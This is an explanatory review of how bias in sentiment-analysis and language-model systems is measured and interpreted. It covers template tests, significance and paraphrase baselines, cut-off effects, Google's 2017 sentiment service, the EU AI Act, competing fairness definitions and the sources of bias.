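Czarnowska and colleagues tested seven characteristics and found the least bias for nationality on their bias measures. Yet the differences between nationalities were statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.016 for a two-class system and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a three-class system.

Czarnowska and colleagues sorted countries into six groups by economic output, scored 60 templates for each group, and applied the Friedman test. This test ranks the groups within each template and checks whether some consistently rank higher, but it does not measure how far apart the scores are. If the six groups came out in the same order in all 60 templates, the p-value would be around 10⁻⁶², whether neighbouring groups differed by 0.1 or by 0.0001. A tiny p-value therefore shows that a difference is consistent but does not show how large it is.

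Significance can also depend on how many classes a system outputs. In a comparison of male and female names, the p-value was 0.87 for the two-class system and 0.000003 for the three-class one. Both were RoBERTa models trained on tweets from the same competition, but the two-class system's training data included no neutral tweets. An auditor who tested only the two-class system would have found no evidence of gender bias.

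### Do the sentences measure bias at all?

In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined what each of four sets of paired test sentences was meant to measure and whether its pairs could measure it. The title refers to a test that begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon and continues with sentences about an exchange student. Its dataset lists it as a test of racial stereotypes.

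Blodgett and colleagues estimated from samples that between 0% and 58% of the tests, depending on the set, had none of the faults they identified. Their estimate for CrowS-Pairs, which Kardkovács and colleagues also ran through sentiment models, was 3%, or 7% ignoring basic errors such as misspellings. Hand-written sentences are therefore not a safe replacement for templates.

None of the four sets was built for sentiment analysis, but Blodgett and colleagues expect many of the faults to arise wherever researchers write contrasting pairs. Several clearly apply to sentiment tests:

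- Names are uncertain signals of a group, as with the Spanish names that also suggested social class.
- Many sentences are unnatural, often because of markedness. One pair in CrowS-Pairs contrasts "little black Drew" with "little white Drew".
- Developers seldom analyse which stereotypes their sentences cover. Sets written in the United States may miss prejudices that matter elsewhere, or those against people who belong to two minorities at once.
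- Scoring methods usually give every pair equal weight. A neutral sentence that turns negative when it mentions a persecuted minority counts no more than a pair about two nationalities with no history of discrimination between them.

Simple sentiment templates avoid some of the other faults. The two sentences in a pair usually differ only in the person mentioned, so their scores should clearly be equal. It is less clear how a language model should behave when one sentence in a pair is a stereotype and the other is a true statement.

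Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues argue that their translated templates may reveal a bias even though they can never show that a system has none. Defenders of other imperfect tests can reply in the same way. Yang and colleagues interpret their null results just as cautiously. When they reanalysed a medical dataset, only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did. But the dataset had only 100 cases, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, which would have made the threshold for detecting bias too high.

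A test shows bias, though, only if changing the identity has more effect than harmless rewording. Yang and colleagues also reanalysed a set of prompts about high-stakes decisions, in which changing a person's race, gender or age moved a Llama model's answer by up to one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73%. None of the 14 identity changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase that altered the text by the same amount.

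### What testers should report

Since one template is unreliable, testers should use several wordings and report how much the result depends on them. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does this in two ways that would also work for sentiment templates. First, it removes each template in turn, recalculates the bias, and reports whether its direction ever changes and how far the estimate moves. Second, it draws random samples of whole templates, with replacement, and calculates a confidence interval from the results. Sampling whole templates also keeps one sentence with 20 different emotion words from counting as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

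A report on a bias test should compare the test's edits with harmless edits of the same size, such as paraphrases, because models react more to bigger edits. On two of Yang and colleagues' three medical questions, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 5% or 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 13% or 14%. Running the unchanged text several times is not an adequate substitute, because 12 of the 14 effects that exceeded a model's ordinary random variation were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases.

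Czarnowska and colleagues recommend using at least one measure based on final classes and one based on probabilities, and possibly adding a significance test. Testers should report results for each group and for every measure they chose, whether or not it shows bias. Han and colleagues add that a report should state the number of texts for each group and gold label, how the tester combined results across groups and classes into one number, and why. If a language model refuses to score some texts, the report should also include the refusal rate for each group.

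A short report on an imaginary system could then read: "Over 12 wordings, sentences about women scored 0.011 lower on average than the same sentences about men (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.018). They scored lower in 10 of the 12 wordings. Paraphrases of the same length changed scores by 0.009 on average, but raised them as often as they lowered them. The predicted class changed in 0.6% of pairs, and the system returned a score for every sentence."

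## Does a small difference in score matter in use?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found average differences below 3% of the scale, and wrote that whether differences of this size have serious consequences depends on the application. A shift of 0.03 barely changes an average over a mixed population, but it can put 50% more people from one group below a cut-off. Researchers who use sentiment scores to compare groups can also mistake the tool's error for a real difference between the groups.

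### What a shift of 0.03 does at a cut-off

Suppose a company scores messages from 0 to 1 and flags every message below 0.40. The scores for one group follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Another group sends equally positive messages, but the system scores each one 0.03 lower. For each group,

share flagged = P(Z < (c − μ) / σ)

Here c is the cut-off, μ is the group's mean score, σ is the standard deviation and Z is a standard normal variable. The system flags 15.9% of the first group's messages and 24.2% of the second group's. The table shows the results at other cut-offs.

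| Cut-off | Flagged without the shift | Flagged with the shift | Ratio | Extra flags per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 1.2 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 83 |
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.0 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6 | 2 |

A lower cut-off makes the ratio worse but affects fewer people: at 0.20, the shift adds only two flags per 1,000 messages.

Ranking has a similar effect. If the groups are the same size and staff can read only the lowest-scoring 10% of all messages, they will read 12.6% of the second group's messages and 7.4% of the first group's, so 63% of the messages they read will come from the second group. Whether this helps or harms the second group depends on what the staff do. If they answer unhappy customers first, the second group gets faster service and the first group waits. If they hide hostile comments, the second group loses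 more of its comments. A score that is too high can also do harm, for example by making a distressed patient seem less urgent.

The example probably overstates typical gender and race effects, because it applies a shift from the top of the 2018 range to every message. With a shift of 0.011, the average for the valence systems that favoured European American names, the flagged share would rise only from 15.9% to 18.7%. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that their differences come from changing a single word, and that longer texts with several gendered words might show bigger ones. Jentzsch and Turan's results for whole film reviews suggest otherwise, since only six of their 63 classifiers had an average shift above 0.01.

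The spread of the scores matters as much as the shift. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.10, a shift of 0.03 would raise the share below 0.40 from 30.9% to 36.3%, an increase of less than a fifth. A customer therefore can't work out the consequences from a bias report that gives only the average difference. The customer also needs the distribution of scores on its own texts and the cut-off it plans to use.

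### When only the average counts

A hotel chain might use sentiment scores only to follow the average mood of its guests. If 10% of reviews mention a group and the system scores each of those 0.03 too low, the overall average is 0.003 too low. As long as that share stays at 10%, the error is constant and the chain can still track changes in mood correctly. If the share rises to 40%, the average falls by another 0.009 even though guests' opinions haven't changed.

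Comparing groups is riskier, because the full 0.03 bias appears in the result. Collecting more texts reduces random error but not the bias. With 10,000 texts per group and a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0014. A false difference of 0.03 would then be about 21 standard errors from zero, so a researcher would confidently report it as real. Some researchers instead compare the share of negative posts, as Smirnov and colleagues describe. If scores below 0.40 counted as negative, the same bias would make one group's share over 50% larger than the other's.

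### Google's sentiment service in 2017

The best-known case of bias in a commercial sentiment system involved much larger differences. For Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017), a journalist typed short statements of identity into Google's Cloud Natural Language service, which developers can build into their own products. The service scores text from −1 to 1. It rated "I'm Christian" positive and "I'm a Sikh" even more positive, but "I'm a Jew" slightly negative. It also rated statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman negative, and one about being a dog neutral.

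Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) gives scores for three such statements: 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". The gap between the first and last scores is 20% of the scale, about seven times the 3% in the 2018 tests. A few hand-picked sentences do not show how the service treated longer texts. Motherboard also found that the service reliably scored genders and people's names as neutral, so a test like the Equity Evaluation Corpus might have missed the problem.

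Google apologised. A spokesperson said the company tries to avoid bias but doesn't always succeed, and promised to "correct this specific case" and to work on more inclusive algorithms generally (Matsakis, *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased*).

The coverage prompted a larger study of queer identities, which Eddie Ungless, writing as mxeddie, summarises for general readers in *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023). The study put 30 identity terms, alone and in combination, into templates adapted from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. It ran the resulting 29,472 sentences through services from Google, Amazon and IBM, and through three word-list tools, VADER, AFINN and LIWC.

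By then, Google's service gave sentences about a "gay man" the same average score as sentences about a "man", −0.225. The same was true of "straight", "bisexual", "queer", "asexual" and five other terms. Less common terms still changed the score. Sentences about a "demisexual man" averaged −0.240, and those about a "same gender loving man", a term used by some Black people, averaged −0.086. mxeddie suspects that Google and Amazon had each set their systems to ignore a list of common identity terms. The identical scores fit that explanation well, though neither company confirmed it.

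Google's average score was slightly higher for queer identities than for others (−0.218 against −0.246), so the remaining differences did not all count against queer people. However, it scored queer women lower than queer men (−0.250 against −0.201). That gap is only about 2.5% of the scale, but a customer with a strict cut-off could still notice it.

### Sentiment tools as measuring instruments

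Many researchers use sentiment tools to measure the mood of an online community, the attitudes in political speeches, or similar things. If identity terms change the tool's scores, part of the difference the researchers measure comes from the tool.

LIWC, a word-list program popular in the social sciences, shows how a design choice can cause this unintentionally. It was the only one of the six tools to give queer identities lower scores overall, although its dictionary gave none of the identity terms a negative value. The cause was mainly sentence length. LIWC counts emotional words as a share of all the words in a text, so one joyful word in an eight-word sentence scores 12.5%, but adding "bisexual transgender" lowers that to 10%. Writers seldom add "straight" or "cisgender" because readers assume them by default, so sentences about queer people tend to be longer. A researcher comparing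 the two groups' posts could mistake the effect of length for a difference in mood.

The study recommends checking a tool with the relevant identity terms before using it. After scoring the texts, researchers should look at the words most associated with positive and negative results and read them in context. For example, a slur may be a reclaimed term that the writers use affectionately. Researchers can correct a word list directly, but they may have to replace a commercial service with another.

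Even an unbiased sentiment score may measure the wrong thing. Bestvater and Monroe note in *Sentiment is Not Stance* that sentiment scores are a standard tool for analyzing political texts, although researchers often want to know a text's position on a particular target. For example, a sympathetic description of the discrimination a group faces may score more negative than a bland description of another group.

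Both problems affect research that uses a sentiment classifier to measure bias in what language models write, as Berrayana and colleagues did. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, asked six commercial models to write 200 words about each of 50 groups. They told the model which group the reader belonged to, either in the user's own message or in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model and the user usually cannot see. A RoBERTa classifier then scored how negative each description was. For each described group j, the bias is

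B(j) = maxᵢ s(i, j) − minᵢ s(i, j)

where s(i, j) is the negative sentiment of the description written for readers from group i. In words: how much does the description of one group vary with the reader? Neumann and colleagues averaged this over the described groups and compared the two placements. The average was higher with the system prompt for five of the six models. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and close to zero for GPT-4o mini.

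Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment classifiers are biased, but argue that comparing conditions partly solves the problem because the bias affects them all similarly. This works if the classifier adds a fixed amount for the group described. Suppose descriptions of Muslims have a true negativity of 0.20 for one reader and 0.30 for another, and the classifier adds 0.10 whenever a text mentions Muslims. The scores become 0.30 and 0.40, which still differ by 0.10. But if descriptions of Christians also have a true negativity of 0.20 for the first reader and the classifier adds nothing to them, that reader's descriptions score 0.30 for Muslims and 0.20 for Christians, a difference that comes entirely from the classifier.

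The correction can also fail when the reader's identity appears in the text. Many of the responses opened with phrases such as "From a Socialist perspective", so the classifier may have reacted to the reader's group as well as the group described. If these openings were more common when the identity was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, the system prompt would look more biased for that reason alone. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because some descriptions clearly differed in tone. When the identity was in the system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a socialist that centrists help to preserve inequality and told a nationalist that centrists lack courage. When it was in the user's message, the model gave both readers similar, neutral descriptions.

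### Do different scoring tools give the same answer?

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* calls a scoring tool's uneven treatment of groups "differential metric bias". The survey compared groups' average scores on existing fairness datasets, using VADER, a toxicity scorer and a classifier of "regard" (how favourably a text portrays a group). VADER gave men and women identical average scores on a set of sentences that differ only in the pronoun. On CrowS-Pairs, its average difference between the two sentences in a pair was not significant overall, but the difference varied widely by topic. Stereotypical sentences scored 0.43 lower than their counterparts for social class, 0.26 lower for disability and 0.16 lower for age. The survey attributes the social class result largely to the negative value that VADER's word list gives to "poor".

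Regard scores were often steadier. In Reddit comments, they differed by less than 0.02 between majority and minority groups, while VADER scored comments about sexual minorities 0.054 lower. According to the survey, a steady score may also mean that the classifier misses subtle insults. The survey recommends calibrating scoring tools, using several of them and reporting each type of bias separately.

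However, some of its evidence for bias in the tools is weak. In StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes written by online workers, VADER gave sentences about gender an average score of 0.202 and sentences about race 0.114. The two groups contain different sentences, so the gap may exist because the workers wrote harsher things about race.

### How much direct evidence of harm is there?

There is good evidence that commercial sentiment services have given biased scores, but very little evidence of how those scores affected people. The 2018 test, the reports on Google and the study of queer identities don't trace whether a biased score led to a delayed reply, a hidden comment or a refused service. But anyone who tried Google's public demonstration in 2017 could see it rate "I'm gay" as negative, which is itself a representational harm.

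The lack of documented losses is weak evidence that none occurred. People rarely know that a system has scored their message, and outsiders cannot usually see a company's cut-offs or what its staff do with flagged texts. A company could learn more by sending counterfactual pairs through its whole process and counting how often the final decision changes. If staff read every flagged message and correct the mistakes, a biased score may do little more than take up their time, but each additional flag affects a writer directly when the system hides messages automatically.

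### Does the EU AI Act cover systems that read only text?

The European Union's AI Act has rules for emotion recognition, but they generally do not cover systems that analyse only text. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The wording of a message is not biometric data. The Act's high-risk category for emotion recognition and its duty to inform people exposed to such systems both depend on this definition.

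Article 5(1)(f), which bans inferring emotions at work and in education, is less clear because it does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as limited to such data. Their examples include sentiment analysis of written text, which is allowed under the ban, and inferring emotions from the way someone types, which is not. An employer's system that scores the words in staff emails is therefore outside the ban, while one that infers mood from typing rhythm or tone of voice is covered unless it serves medical or safety purposes. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the article differently.

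A text-only system can still be high-risk because of its purpose. The Act's list includes systems for assessing job applicants, evaluating workers and classifying emergency calls, with exceptions for some that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A tool that only sorts hotel reviews by sentiment is not on the list, so the Act does not require its provider to do this.

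## Which notion of fairness should a sentiment system meet?

No single definition of fairness suits every sentiment system. Template tests assume that a score should not depend on the identity term, which is reasonable for "My sister feels angry" but not for sentences whose emotional meaning depends on who they are about. Comparisons of error rates and of average scores make other assumptions, and a system can pass one test while failing another. The right definition depends largely on what the system is meant to measure and whom its errors could hurt, and researchers often leave both unstated.

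### What each test assumes

| Test | A system passes if | Definition assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Template tests and counterfactual edits | Both texts in a pair get the same score | Invariance |
| Comparisons of error rates | It is equally accurate for every group on texts with the same gold label | Equalised odds |
| Comparisons of average scores | Every group gets the same average score or share of positive labels | Demographic parity |

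The definition that Garg and colleagues proposed for text is based on invariance, which is narrower than counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) distinguishes two ways of changing a person's group in a thought experiment. The first changes only the group. The second, which counterfactual fairness uses, also changes whatever depends on the group, such as the colour of the car a driver buys.

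A template test uses the first kind. A system could therefore pass every template test and still violate counterfactual fairness, for example by giving low scores to phrases that one group of writers prefers.

A template test that reports only the average difference between groups checks an even weaker condition than invariance, because score changes in opposite directions cancel out. It amounts to a test of demographic parity on matched sentences.

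### How the definitions conflict

Suppose a developer replaces every identity term with the same placeholder before the text reaches the model. "My sister sent the soup back" and "My brother sent the soup back" become identical, so the counterfactual gap is zero. The developer then collects 100 positive reviews from each of two groups of writers. Writers in the first group tend to say "Absolutely loved it", and those in the second "Can't complain, we'll be back". The system recognises 90 of the first group's reviews as positive and 70 of the second's. It satisfies invariance but violates equalised odds, because its true positive rates for the two groups differ by 20 percentage points.

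Garg and colleagues saw a similar result when they used placeholders in their toxicity classifier. The counterfactual gap fell to zero, but the average difference between groups in the share of toxic comments the classifier recognised rose from 0.082 to 0.114.

Invariance and equalised odds are independent, so a better model could satisfy both. Demographic parity and equalised odds are harder to combine. If 60% of the texts about one group and 30% of those about another are truly positive, a perfectly accurate system labels the same percentages positive. It satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity by 30 percentage points. With 100 texts about each group, a developer would have to mislabel at least 30 of the 200 to reach parity.

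The conflict also affects systems that make mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of truly positive texts in the two groups, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates, which equalised odds makes the same for both. Each group's rate of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, so the difference between the groups is

(p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the difference in the example is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. This difference disappears only if the groups have the same share of positive texts or if the two rates are equal. If the rates are equal, the system labels positive and negative texts as positive equally often, which makes it useless.

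Demographic parity is therefore a poor general requirement for sentiment analysis. If a hotel treats one group of guests worse than another, those guests' reviews should be more negative, and a system that forced the groups' average scores to match would hide the problem.

Parity is more useful when there is an independent reason to expect the same mix of opinions across groups. Czarnowska and colleagues used 20 positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative templates for every group, so the true share of positive texts is the same for each, and a gap in positive labels must come from the system's errors. When nobody trusts the gold labels, a gap in real texts can also be a reason to investigate.

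### The case for invariance

The main argument for invariance is that a person's identity is not evidence of sentiment. "Latoya feels angry" and "Katie feels angry" state the same emotion, and neither name indicates how strong it is. If a system predicts more anger for Latoya, the extra anger comes from an association with the name.

A template test applies the procedure of an audit study to software. In an audit study, an established way of detecting discrimination between people, researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a sign of the applicant's group. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, from 2004, in which résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding ones. The paper also quotes a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on employment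 discrimination, which describes a test in which courts "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

Invariance is also easy to check, since it needs no gold labels and no information about writers. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) think that researchers rely on invariance too much, partly because it is easy to check and partly because they can apply it without considering history or social context.

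### When the two texts deserve different scores

Asymmetric counterfactuals are the main difficulty for invariance. A system that must give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same score has to either miss the insult in the first or treat the harmless second remark as an insult. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal predictions in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group, because the system can no longer recognise attacks on that group.

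The problem also arises without insults. In 2014, when Islamic State was killing and enslaving Yazidis in northern Iraq, one person there might have written "The fighters asked my religion, and I said Yazidi", and another the same sentence ending in "Sunni". The first writer would have been in mortal danger and the second probably not. An aid organisation that scans messages for fear would want the first to score higher, but a template test would count the difference in scores as bias.

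Some published templates come close to this, such as "It's scary how they treat ___ people" and "Being ___ makes life really hard" from Czarnowska and colleagues' set. Both are negative whichever group fills the blank, so it is fair to expect a system to assign the same class for every group. It is less clear that the probabilities should be equal, because readers may find the complaint plausible for one group and sarcastic for another.

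Defenders of invariance can reply that testers should require equal scores only for symmetric pairs. Garg and colleagues approximated this by analysing non-toxic comments separately. They reasoned that replacing the group in a harmless comment usually produces another harmless comment, while an attack on a vulnerable group may lose its force when it names a different group. They acknowledged exceptions, such as a harmless comment about "black power" that becomes one about "white power". They also did not expect labels to separate symmetric from asymmetric pairs as clearly in sentiment analysis. The Yazidi writer's message, which contains no negative word, illustrates why.

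Garg and colleagues compared their original classifier with one trained to give counterfactual pairs nearly equal scores. Among toxic comments that mention identity terms, the new classifier missed 83 that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. In 20 other cases only the new classifier was right, and none of those had an asymmetric counterfactual. This suggests that asymmetry accounts for about a third of the new errors, but the estimate relies on the judgment of one person, who had helped to design the method.

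A drawback of leaving out asymmetric pairs is that someone must decide which pairs they are. Suppose a system's scores differ by 0.02 within each of 80 pairs and by 0.20 within each of 20 others. The counterfactual gap is (80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.20)/100 = 0.056. A tester who decides that the 20 pairs are asymmetric can report a gap of 0.02, and a developer who wants a good result has an incentive to agree. Garg and colleagues note that the right decision also varies with the task and with the cultural sensitivities of the system's users. A tester can limit this discretion by choosing the exclusions before running the system, involving members of the groups concerned, and publishing the excluded pairs.

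Testers could also keep every pair and ask people to rate both texts. If h is the average human rating and f the system's score, the quantity to check is

|(f(x) − f(x′)) − (h(x) − h(x′))|

For a symmetric pair, the human ratings are equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary difference in scores. Suppose raters give the Yazidi message 0.80 for fear and the Sunni message 0.30, while the system gives them 0.60 and 0.30. The system's scores differ by 0.30 and the raters' by 0.50, so the result is |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.20. The system reacts too little to the danger, but under a test of invariance any reaction would count as an error. The method's weakness is that it depends on the raters. If they imagine more anger when they read a Black person's name, their stereotype counts as correct.

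### Can anyone change only a person's race?

A more fundamental objection comes from Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. Its target is the idea that discrimination is whatever difference remains when two people are identical except for race. The argument has three steps:

1. Race is not a biological trait that can be separated from the rest of a person. Slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions created racial categories and gave them their meaning.
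2. Because of that history, a change of race also changes what other facts about the person mean. An employer may read the same high-school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé, knowing that many cities have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods.
3. There is therefore no effect of "race alone" to measure, however carefully researchers match the applicants.

Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies valuable. In her view, they are convincing because most people already believe that employers should treat the particular applicants being compared alike. To call a difference discriminatory, a researcher needs a theory of what the racial categories are and a moral view of how people in them should be treated.

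*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends this criticism to attempts to build fair classifiers. For sentiment analysis, Garg and colleagues can reply directly that their tests change words rather than people. Replacing "Latoya" with "Katie" is a precise operation that doesn't require imagining how Latoya's life would have differed if she were white.

The reply works for the edit itself, but it does not establish what a change in score means, because an identity term carries other associations. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point to studies in which typically Black names led people to form beliefs about a person's income and criminal record. A researcher might count those beliefs as part of the effect of race or try to remove them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this choice depends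 on which beliefs it is fair to act on, and that researchers cannot settle it with a statistical method.

They give the example of a prosecutor who reads about two people, one Black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The place of arrest is the same, but the cases still differ because the prosecutor would expect to find the Black person there and not the white one.

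The same thing can happen in a sentiment test. "Jamal was stopped by the police again" may suggest weary anger to a reader who knows how often police stop Black men, while "Frank was stopped by the police again" may suggest a careless driver. Swapping the names cannot show whether the two sentences deserve the same score, which is a question about meaning and fairness. The objection applies much less to "Jamal feels angry" because that sentence names the emotion. It therefore matters little for most of the 2018 templates but a great deal for realistic texts, in which the system has to infer the emotion.

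Other philosophers defend causal tests. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* lists three common responses to the problem of changing only race: study the discriminator's perception of race, divide race into components, or abandon counterfactual methods, as Kohler-Hausmann does. Mossé and colleagues propose another, which is to treat race as a high-level description of many lower-level facts, just as "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at every shade of red, redness causes the pecking, even though nobody can make an object red without giving it a particular shade. Likewise, race can cause worse treatment even though nobody can change it without changing some of the facts that make it up.

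Their approach requires researchers to state which lower-level facts belong to the category, and they agree that this involves moral judgment. In a template test, researchers do this through their list of names or labels. Different lists can give different results, as they did when Kohankhaki and colleagues used explicit racial labels instead of names.

A high-level description, such as "the system responds to race", is also accurate only if the lower-level changes it covers, such as swapping individual names, have similar effects. Suppose ten Black names each lower the score by 0.03 in one system, while in another system one of those names lowers it by 0.30 and the other nine have no effect. The average is 0.03 in both cases, but only the first result supports the claim that the system responds to race. The second suggests that the system has learned something about one name.

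The reply about words is weaker for author bias, because nobody can edit a sentence into the one its author would have written as a member of another group.

### Should models sometimes treat groups differently?

Wang and colleagues go beyond allowing exceptions to invariance, arguing that fairness includes recognising relevant differences between groups and that most tests leave this out. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed in 2024, 32 assume that a model should treat every group identically.

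The researchers built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions require distinguishing between two groups and half require treating them equally. Four sets concern facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director by religion. The other four depend on values that the researchers state openly. One question in these sets asks which is more harmful, saying "What do Africans do to buy food? Take loans" or saying the same about Europeans, or whether both are equally harmful. The intended answer is the remark about Africans.

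Wang and colleagues use two measures:

- **Difference awareness** = C/N, where N is the number of questions that call for a distinction and C is the number of those on which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** = C/(C + W), where W is the number of questions calling for equal treatment on which the model picks a group anyway.

A model might pick the right group on 900 of 1,000 questions that call for treating groups differently, but also pick a group on 600 of 1,000 that call for equal treatment. Its difference awareness would be 900/1,000 = 0.90 and its contextual awareness 900/1,500 = 0.60. The second measure penalises a model for picking a group when the question calls for equal treatment.

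Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, two models from 2024, scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these measures. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. In some cases, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed its answer to say that neither gender was.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can recognise such differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, first decide whether group membership should matter and then answer the question. On the four value-based datasets, this two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 model-dataset combinations.

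However, the models often got the first step badly wrong. Group membership should have mattered in 50% of the questions in each set. Llama 3 8B labelled it relevant in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 10.6% to 96.7%, depending on the set. A model that nearly always labels group membership relevant will tend to score well on difference awareness, so part of the improvement may come from replacing one crude rule with another. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct first-step decision produced about the same final answers as giving them the opposite one.

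None of these questions involves a sentiment score, and how they apply to sentiment analysis depends on what the score represents. The remarks about Africans and Europeans use the same words in the same tone, so a system that rates tone should score them equally, but a system that estimates how hurtful a remark is might reasonably score them differently. A developer who accepts Wang and colleagues' argument would need a test set with both pairs that should score the same and pairs that should score differently, and would report the results for each kind.

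### Whose sentiment, and what harm?

The dispute over asymmetric pairs is partly about what sentiment is. *The Sentiment Problem* (Venkit, Srinath and colleagues, 2023) examines 189 peer-reviewed papers on sentiment analysis and criticises the field for lacking explicit definitions of sentiment. Mohammad lists nine kinds of task that researchers group under emotion recognition. They include inferring what the speaker feels, what the speaker thinks of a product or person, what a reader feels, and how emotional the language is, regardless of whose emotions they are.

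Whether a pair is symmetric depends on which of these tasks the system performs. The table gives a plausible judgment of whether the two scores should match.

| Pair | Tone of the words | Writer's feelings | Writer's attitude to the group | Reader's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My sister feels angry" / "My brother feels angry" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| "The fighters asked my religion, and I said Yazidi" / "… Sunni" | Yes | No | Yes | No |
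| "That's so gay" / "That's so straight" | No | No | No | No |

Two testers who agree about fairness could therefore still disagree about the second pair, if one assumes that the system rates language and the other that it detects distress. Mohammad observes that many systems capture only how emotional the language is, even when their stated goal is something else, and that users often wrongly assume that a ready-made system performs the task they have in mind.

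The choice of task also affects tests of equalised odds, because it determines whether writers or annotators should supply the gold labels. Mohammad warns that a majority vote among annotators may leave out the perceptions of smaller groups. Mohammad also argues that no system can determine a person's true emotional state, and that developers should claim at most to detect what someone is trying to convey or what others perceive.

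The term "bias" is often as vague as "sentiment". Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues found in their 2020 survey that papers on bias frequently had vague motivations and did not explain why the behaviour they measured was harmful, or to whom. Without that explanation, a tester has no basis for choosing a definition of fairness. A score difference of 0.03 between "my aunt" and "my uncle" might demean women, delay replies to them or do nothing, and the right test depends on which. If the concern is demeaning portrayal, neutral sentences should receive the same score whichever group they mention. If the concern is slower service for some customers, the developer needs to know how often the system misses urgent messages from each group.

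### What each position would have a developer test

Suppose a company uses a sentiment system to find angry complaints and answer them first. The positions lead to different checks.

| Position | What the company should test | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Swap identity terms in its own customers' messages, and reword the same messages harmlessly for comparison | Swaps move the scores more than rewording does |
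| Equalised odds | Ask customers in each group how angry they were, then compare error rates | The system misses more of the angry customers in one group |
| Demographic parity | Compare the share of each group's messages that the system flags | The shares differ although the groups received the same service |
| Difference awareness | Combine pairs that should match with pairs that should differ | The system separates the first kind or fails to separate the second |
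| Kohler-Hausmann's view | Write down what each identity term suggests and which of those associations would be unfair to act on, then test for them | The scores reflect an association that the company has judged unfair |
| Criticism of the concept | State whose anger the score represents, and check that the gold labels record it | The labels measure something else, such as swearing |

The last check should come first, because the correct answers in most of the other tests depend on it. After that, this company has most reason to test invariance and equalised odds, each of which can detect a problem that the other would miss. Swapping names would show whether the system adds anger to messages that mention certain people, and comparing error rates would show whether it overlooks customers who complain politely.

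A social scientist who compares the moods of two communities needs equalised odds more than invariance, because unequal error rates would distort the comparison. For a news monitor that rates how articles portray religious groups, invariance matters most, with exceptions that members of those groups have reviewed.

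## Where does the bias come from?

A developer who finds bias with one of these tests still has to work out which part of the system caused it. The labelled texts, the annotators, the word embeddings and any pre-trained model could each contribute. Experiments have isolated the effects of labelled texts and word embeddings most clearly. The evidence on annotators is less direct, and researchers can rarely tell when during training a large language model acquired a bias.

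### The labelled tweets

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not explain the bias in most of the 219 submissions because they knew too little about the resources each team used. But they knew what went into their own baseline, a support vector machine whose only inputs were the single words in the competition's training tweets. It used no word list, embeddings or pre-trained model, so it could have learned an association between a word and an emotion only from the labelled tweets.

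The baseline tended to predict more anger, fear and sadness for sentences about men and higher valence for sentences about women. The gap between its most extreme gender differences in the two directions was 0.09 to 0.2, depending on the task. Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that some gendered words appeared more often in tweets with certain emotion labels. For example, if "he" is common in tweets labelled angry, the system learns to predict slightly more anger whenever "he" appears. The organisers built the dataset by searching Twitter for emotion words and asking people to label the results, which is a common method.

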